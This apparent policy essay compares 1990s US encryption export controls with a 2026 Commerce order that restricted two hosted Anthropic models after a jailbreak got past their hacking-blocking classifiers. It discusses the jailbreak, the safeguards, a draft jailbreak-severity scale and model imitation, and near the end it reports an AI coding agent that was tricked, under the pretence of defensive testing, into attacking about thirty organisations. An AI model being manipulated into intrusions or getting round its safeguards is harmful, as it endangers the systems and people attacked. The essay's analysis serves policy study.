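# Lessons from encryption export controls for restricting a single AI capability

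## How the United States restricted encryption, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds the right secret can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the United States government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. It required a licence to export encryption products, software and know-how, and readily approved only products weak enough to break. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The government loosened these controls in stages during the 1990s and dropped most of the rest in January 2000. Throughout this period, it was trying to restrict one thing that software can do while leaving the rest of the software trade alone. That history is relevant to whether a government in 2026 could withhold one ability of general-purpose AI, such as writing code or finding flaws in software, without withholding the whole system.

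### Ciphers, keys and the arithmetic of strength

A cipher is a procedure that turns a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. The key is a string of ones and zeros that the cipher combines with the message. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but lacks the key can try every possible key, an attack known as brute force.

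The key length, the number of bits in the key, determines how long it takes to try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 values, about a trillion. A 56-bit key has sixteen more bits, so it has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many values. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month. The same machine would have needed roughly 5,500 years to break a 56-bit one.

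If an attacker's computing power doubles every eighteen months, 16 extra bits add 24 years of protection, and the 72 further bits that separate a 56-bit key from a 128-bit key add another 108. This assumes a cipher with no mathematical shortcut, since a badly designed one can be broken quickly whatever its key length. For the defender, a long key costs about as much to build into a product and run as a short one. Customers noticed this in the late 1990s, which made any compromise on key length hard to sustain.

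### Two licensing systems

Two departments licensed exports under different laws. The State Department controlled arms through its Munitions List. The Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Until 1996 almost all encryption was on the Munitions List, because for decades armies, embassies and spies had been nearly the only customers.

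Each munitions licence covered one product and one customer, and approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business buyer would wait. Software companies that sold through resellers might not know who the final customer was. The State Department could also refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer could get a comparable product from a supplier outside the United States. The Commerce Department had to weigh this factor, known as foreign availability, for ordinary dual-use goods. *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 legal survey by the Congressional Research Service, points out that companies also could not contest the classification in court. The arms-export statute bars judges from reviewing what the government puts on the Munitions List.

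The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, which strong encryption makes harder, and protects the government's own. It advised both departments on how sensitive a product was, who would use it, and whether it belonged on the Munitions List, so it had a large say in which encryption could leave the country.

The rules covered knowledge as well as products. An American who explained controlled technology to a foreigner at a conference in California could legally count as exporting it. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export.

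One country's export controls achieve little if its allies sell the same goods. From 1949 the United States coordinated its controls with most of western Europe, and with other allies such as Japan, through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM also treated encryption as a munition. After the Cold War the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, with 33 members that included former adversaries. All members agree on a common list of goods, but each government decides what to license, so the rules can differ considerably between countries such as Denmark and France.

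### From controlling research to controlling products

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people communicating secretly had to agree on a key beforehand, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a linked pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This let strangers communicate securely over an open network, and internet commerce later depended on it.

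A year later the government itself added to the supply of civilian encryption by issuing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that IBM had designed. The government wanted it to protect its own unclassified data, and banks and other businesses also adopted it. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, and the NSA's part in the redesign made outsiders suspect sabotage. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) concludes that the shorter key clearly weakened the cipher, but that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

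The NSA first responded to the new public research by trying to control it. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group might break export law, but the talk went ahead after the group consulted the university's lawyers. The agency also put a secrecy order, later lifted, on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin. In 1980 it offered to take over funding cryptography research from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy, but the White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the work. The NSA wanted something like the law on atomic weapons, under which information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. According to the National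 Research Council, the agency asked for only a few changes to papers in roughly the first fifteen years of the scheme.

The controls did affect products. Diffie and Landau, who opposed export control and worked for a computer company that suffered from it, nevertheless call it "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, inside the United States as well as outside. The domestic effect arose because companies often built only one version of their software, the exportable one. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for the home market cost money, had to work with the weaker one, and made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. Export controls therefore achieved part of the effect of a domestic ban on strong encryption, although the government had no such law and never seriously asked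 Congress for one.

By the early 1990s the State Department generally approved exports with keys of up to 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and for the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products using either of two approved RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick approval. This made the 40-bit limit close to a standard. The result was export-grade encryption, which companies deliberately weakened so that they could sell it abroad.

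Forty-bit encryption suited neither businesses nor the NSA particularly well. A home computer could break it in a month, so it was too weak to protect a business plan. But the NSA's intercept equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, and it could not read encrypted ones in that time. While few people used encryption, the agency could pick out the encrypted messages and keep them all. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, this sorting would have failed, even though the agency could still have broken any single message.

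### Clipper and key escrow

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. It was the first such device backed by a large corporation's marketing, and officials expected a mass market for phones that the police could not tap. On 16 April 1993 the new Clinton administration responded by announcing an encryption chip called Clipper.

Clipper offered strong encryption on the condition that the government kept a copy of each chip's key. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher whose 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. Each chip had a unique key, and the government's copy was split in two, with one part held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other by the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts and decrypt the calls. This arrangement is called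 key escrow. It appealed to officials because it seemed to resolve the dilemma by giving citizens good protection against everyone except a government with a court order.

Almost every written comment that NIST received opposed the plan. NIST adopted it anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone outside government wanted it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America, attributes the plan's end to a technical flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994. The flaw may have ended the chip, but the policy continued for several more years. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a version for computer data in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. By 1996 officials had changed the name to key recovery, because "escrow" had come to suggest the government holding everyone's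 keys, and because companies sometimes lose their own keys and want them back.

### Export permission as a bargaining chip, 1996 to 1998

In May 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, thirteen of whose sixteen members held security clearances, advised the government to relax the controls step by step and to make DES products easy to export. The administration did loosen the rules that autumn, but it tied the change to key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a companion report of January 2001, sets out the terms:

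- Products with key recovery could go abroad with keys of any length.
- Products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery could go abroad after a one-time review, if the company undertook to develop a recovery system within two years.
- Licences for those 56-bit products ran for six months at a time, and a company that fell behind on its recovery system lost its renewal.

The same package, in force from 30 December 1996, moved commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce. Industry had asked for this for years, but it changed less than might be expected. The licensing staff moved over from State, the Justice Department gained a vote, and the administration dropped the foreign-availability test for encryption, the part of Commerce's system that exporters most wanted.

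More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is hard to know how many were sincere. RSA Data Security's head, Jim Bidzos, belonged to the alliance but also attacked key recovery in the *New York Times*. In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh went further than the administration and told the Senate that encryption sold in the United States should also have key recovery built in. Vice President Al Gore then described this as the FBI's own view.

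The scheme also needed other countries to cooperate, because foreign customers would buy encryption without a spare key if France or Germany sold it. In 1997 the OECD, whose 29 members were mostly rich democracies, issued guidelines under which governments "may" allow lawful access to keys but did not have to. That October the European Commission opposed key escrow, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet. By 1998 the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, was saying that the policy was right but its implementation had failed.

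In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. After a one-time review, companies could export them to every country except seven that the administration listed as sponsors of terrorism. It also began allowing exports of stronger products to insurers, health-care firms, online merchants and the subsidiaries of American companies. By then private groups had broken 56-bit keys in public, and customers wanted 128-bit keys. It is doubtful that they needed them, since the systems around the cipher were usually weaker than the cipher, but the longer key had no drawback for them.

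Meanwhile, American negotiators tried to get allied countries to adopt the same controls. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits and to review anything stronger under their national rules. On paper this tightened the rules, because the earlier Wassenaar text had exempted all mass-market encryption software. If the members had enforced the agreement, American companies would have lost their best argument against the controls, which was that foreign companies could sell encryption that American companies could not.

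### The reversal of 1999 and 2000

The members did not enforce it as Washington had hoped. Diffie and Landau attribute much of this to an April 1999 report for the European Parliament on ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Europeans who suspected the United States of industrial espionage were reluctant to keep their own encryption weak for its benefit. The report probably mostly hardened existing attitudes, since the Commission had already come out against key escrow eighteen months earlier.

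Pressure was also growing in Congress. A bill called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption, would have written liberal export rules into law. By mid-1999 it had 257 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority of the 435 members but short of the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Five committees had reported conflicting versions, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees had changed the bill to do nearly the opposite of what it originally proposed. The administration therefore faced a vote it might lose, and a statute would have taken away the discretion it had under regulations.

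On 16 September 1999 Gore, a candidate for president who needed Silicon Valley's support, announced that key length would no longer decide what companies could export. The rules followed on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products of any key length to any non-government user outside the seven listed countries after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish within thirty days. "Retail" roughly meant products sold widely and in volume without being tailored to each customer. Source code that anyone could read and use without paying royalties needed only a notice to the Commerce Department. The administration also promised that foreigners working for American firms in the United States would no longer need a licence to work on encryption.

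Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and exporters still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. National communications systems are the main target of American signals intelligence, so these are the controls the NSA would have wanted to keep if others had to be loosened.

Even this settlement lasted only a few months. In June 2000 the European Union announced free trade in encryption among its members and close partners, including the United States. On 17 July the Clinton administration matched it by dropping licence requirements for exports to the fifteen EU states and eight other countries, including exports to their governments. The rule that carried this out (Federal Register, 2000) also freed compiled programs that their authors gave away.

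### What made the government give way

The best direct evidence of why the policy ended is Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, which draws on interviews with eleven people from the 1990s dispute, including former officials of the NSA, the White House and the Commerce Department. Most attributed the change to industry's warning that it would lose its foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. The interviewees gave less weight to the free encryption program PGP and to court rulings that source code is protected speech, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the rulings and the public outcry over privacy had ended the policy.

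This conclusion is somewhat uncertain. The eleven people were recalling events more than twenty years old, and several of them had lobbied for the winning side. They were also asked why key escrow failed, which is a narrower question than why the export limits ended. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, adds that nobody examined industry's claim very closely. He suggests that companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey with the keys held there, but that no one in government had the standing to say customers would accept this.

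Still, the dates support the commercial explanation. The final concession followed the European one within weeks, and it is hard to see what else changed between June and July 2000. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at Commerce, recalls that government officials made a related argument. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products, which the government could examine, than Israeli or Russian ones, which it knew nothing about.

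Diffie and Landau add some slower causes. The controls were designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers, but by the late 1990s loose groups of programmers in many countries were writing software together and publishing the source code. The Defense Department wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would contain good encryption only if its makers could also export it. Officials had also publicly defended the policy by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles rather than about spying on other states. That argument supported court orders against individual suspects, which the police needed. Bulk interception, which the NSA needed, gradually dropped out of the proposals, and the intelligence agencies became less enthusiastic about supporting them.

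### The rules that remain in 2026

The United States still controls encryption exports, although people often say it abolished the controls in 2000. *Encryption items*, section 742.15 of the EAR, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export controlled encryption to every country except Canada. The change in 2000 broadened the exceptions to this requirement. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, section 740.17, sets out the main one, License Exception ENC, which allows most products to be exported without a licence if the exporter classifies them and, in many cases, reports on them.

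| What the exporter is sending | What the EAR require in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mass-market products | Classification, usually by the company itself; after that the special encryption controls no longer apply |
| Other ordinary commercial products | Self-classification and a report by 1 February each year, unless BIS has classified the product |
| Encryption chips and programming libraries that are not mass-market, and products with non-standard ciphers | A classification request to BIS, then a 30-day wait for customers outside a list of favoured countries |
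| Large network equipment, unpublished source code, network-penetration tools, code-breaking products | A classification request, sales reports twice a year, and a licence for many government customers |
| Published source code | Nothing for standard ciphers; notice by email for non-standard ones |
| Anything that relies on License Exception ENC, to embargoed countries or state sponsors of terrorism | The exception does not apply |

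The burden on exporters has shrunk since 2000. A rule in the Federal Register (2010) replaced the 30-day review of most mass-market products with registration and a yearly report. Amendments in March 2021 ended the yearly report for most of those products, according to Mondaq's *Export control reminder encryption reporting deadline is February 1 2023*. Key length now matters mainly for reporting. A company that lengthens the key in a product BIS has already classified under the 30-day procedure must tell the government before shipping the new version.

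These rules are still in force. BIS left section 742.15 unchanged in its official text of April 2026, and the yearly report form in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* was still in force that August. BIS's large amendment of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with AI chips and data centres, and its summary mentions no change to encryption. Other countries also license encryption. Britain stopped issuing a special open licence for cryptographic goods on 1 December 2026, but only to move exporters onto its military and dual-use licences, as Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026) explains.

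Copies of the classification requests and reports go to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The government can no longer stop most strong encryption from leaving the country, but it still learns a good deal about what leaves. It has also kept one limit based on use rather than strength. An exporter may not rely on the exception to export code-breaking or network-penetration tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them against computer systems without the owner's permission.

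### Weights, services and single capabilities

A trained AI model consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. The provider of such a hosted model can place safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, between the user and the model's full abilities. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Once they have released an open-weight model in this way, they control neither its users nor its safeguards. A single capability is one thing that a general-purpose model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The main example here is code generation, which means producing working source code from a description, an example or existing code. An encryption product of 1996 had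 a cipher that did one job and a key whose bits an official could count. But a general-purpose model uses the same weights to write code, translate letters and explain tax forms, so a government that wants to license only code generation must decide whether the licence applies to the weights, the service, the customer or the generated code.

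## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic hosted both models, so users never received the weights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had not previously claimed control over an AI model itself or treated access to one as an export. Commerce lifted the order after eighteen days, once Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and promised to cooperate on later releases.

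### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use such models to find and repair flaws in their own software. An arrangement in which a provider or government vets users first is called trusted access.

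Fable 5 went to the general public with much heavier safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In effect, the company was trying to sell a general-purpose model to everyone while reserving one of its capabilities for vetted users. The plan depended on the safeguards, because anyone who fully bypassed them would have something close to Mythos 5.

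Within days, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

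The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. A dispute over Mythos was probably more relevant to the June order. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier version of the model, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about fifty more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off the telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos a couple of weeks before the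 order. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

### The letter of 12 June

On the Friday, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that users could get the same results from other models already on the market, but the officials were not persuaded. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. By 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

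Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

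The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it covered deemed exports, so giving access to a Canadian working in Chicago counted as an export, as did giving access to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the service, and the order took effect at once, so it could comply only by shutting out its American customers too. Encryption controls had also affected American customers, but through a choice that software companies made over years and could have made differently, whereas Anthropic had a few hours.

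The document was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular items, without making a general rule. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about named customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that these letters often come before a public rule, and that no earlier one was nearly as broad.

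Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

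Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding against every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June (US House of Representatives, 2026) whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained on sale.

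### What each side said about the reasons

The government's public case was mostly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in responding to the jailbreak, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI security, and they thought the company had not taken them seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. People close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused a fix, and that the first call had contained only the demand to withdraw Fable 5, with no technical details.

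Officials may also have had a reason that they did not give Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls. The report rests on one unnamed source, but the suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak does not. Vetted partners already had the capability with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. A suspected leak to China would also fit the military-intelligence ground in the letter.

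Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, said the demonstration the company had seen had turned up a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

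Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which contradicts Anthropic's account. Anthropic gave more detail and named models on which others could repeat the test, but it was judging its own product. Officials have offered no comparable evidence in public.

The two sides also disagreed about how good safeguards have to be. Government negotiators reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had said that this was probably impossible for any company, and that it aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic objected that Commerce had acted without a transparent process set down in law, but it did not dispute that the government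 should be able to block unsafe releases.

### How the restrictions ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but resumed, and Lutnick sent a second letter on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

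Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because it had few enough customers for officials to review by name. They could not do this for Fable 5, which the public used. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the organisations on the list were American. Foreign partners that had been using the model to defend their own systems therefore remained without access.

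Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued negotiating over its other partners.

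The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the original safeguards, whose failure had supposedly justified the order.

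Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. No agreed scale existed in June, so the two sides had no common way to settle how serious the jailbreak was.

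### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House also asked its main rival, OpenAI, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to give the model to a small group of partners before a wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

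OpenAI complied, releasing GPT-5.6 in three versions to around 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI called the limited release the best route to a broad one within weeks, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

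This was a request, with no reported threat of penalties. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market in an evening, so it would have been bold to refuse.

### What followed, July to December 2026

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, which he described as CAISI's job. Commerce could therefore stop a product without any other department's formal consent, whereas the encryption rules of 1996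 had added a department to the licensing process.

Kessler was also asked what would happen if the next company did not volunteer its models for review. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer is hard to reconcile with the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary review, in which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes. After Kessler's answer, a company deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what BIS might do if it declined.

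Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, including a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the review covers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline but did not publish the result. Two days later, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration what standards it applied, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal (US Senate, 2026). In September, the framework was still secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the companies that had read it were large, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published.

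At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick with self-regulation for the big developers.

Export law on AI models moved in the same direction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 BIS amendment on remote access to AI chips also deletes the export-control entry for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. By early December, Commerce had issued no general rule on access to AI models. No second letter like the one to Anthropic had become public,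 but the department does not publish such letters and could have sent others.

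## The view that software capabilities cannot be withheld

The June order revived an argument from the encryption dispute, that a government cannot keep a software capability to itself for long because people can copy software. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the encryption controls failed as knowledge spread through academic publishing and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace but poorly on software, and that model weights are more like encryption than centrifuges. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, reach a similar conclusion from the American controls on AI chips.

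Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Copying software costs almost nothing.
2. One public release, in any country, can therefore supply everyone.
3. The people a government most fears will go to the most trouble to get a copy.
4. Law-abiding users obey the controls and so bear most of the loss.
5. Foreigners who lose access, or expect to, build or buy a substitute, and the restricting country loses its influence over them.

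Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and some hold only once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Free copying

Encryption fitted the first claim very well. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP reached foreign users although people had uploaded it only to American sites. Kehl and colleagues recount that the Justice Department investigated him for three years, but copies were already abroad. Ron Rivest, co-inventor of the RSA cipher, wrote in 1998 that strong cryptography "only gets easier to implement — and harder to regulate — over time". A cipher is also a short program that anyone with a personal computer could run.

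Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but the largest models are hard to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for using a model. Most people who use a public model of this size will reach it through a cloud company, which can keep logs and limit what each customer does. Governments had no similar means of control over PGP, and they have much less control over small models, since free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary computers. A ban on code generation would have to be enforced on those computers too.

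Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, so they have nothing to copy. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, leaving customers with no working copy. No exporter of encryption software could have withdrawn products it had already sold in this way.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that keeping weights secret is futile, partly because an adversary can train its own model on a hosted model's answers until the two behave alike. "Futile" seems too strong. Imitation makes secrecy less valuable, but it is much harder than copying a file. The imitator needs a great many answers, its own hardware and a training run, and the provider may notice an account collecting answers in bulk.

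### Whether one release is enough

Nobody can recall published weights, but whether one release is enough to defeat a restriction depends on how long the released capability stays useful. Encryption stayed useful for an unusually long time. Brute force could not break a good cipher with a 128-bit key in 1999 and still cannot, so a person who obtained one copy never needed another. A hacking capability can lose its value sooner, because defenders with this year's model may already have found and repaired the flaws that an attacker with last year's model is looking for.

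Woodward and Rogoyski argue that because better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a determined state can always build last year's model but remains behind the leaders. Withholding the newest model could therefore have some value even when older ones are widely available.

The strength of the argument from a single release depends on which capability is restricted. It is close to decisive against a general ban on code generation, because capable open-weight models are already public and an older model is good enough for most ordinary programming. A model that can write a working booking form today will still be able to write one in five years. An older model is also good enough for the AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review, which exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The argument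 is weaker against a restriction on the most advanced hacking ability.

The supply of new releases could also stop. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Under such controls, foreigners would keep the copies they already have but would not get the next generation.

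### Determined users and everyone else

Zimmermann argued that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, later made the same point to Congress. He said in the late 1990s that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments all had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people around the world still lacked it in the mass-market products they used.

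Davidson meant this as a criticism, but in the second half of his statement he conceded that the controls had worked on most people. Some people had obtained strong encryption, but most were not using it. This difference mattered a great deal to the NSA, because its bulk interception depended on encrypted messages staying rare. It is therefore misleading to say simply that the controls failed, although they did fail to keep strong encryption from determined people.

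This distinction is less reassuring to a government worried about hacking. Interception becomes harder when millions of people encrypt their messages, whereas one competent group with the right tool can do serious damage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by telling it the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

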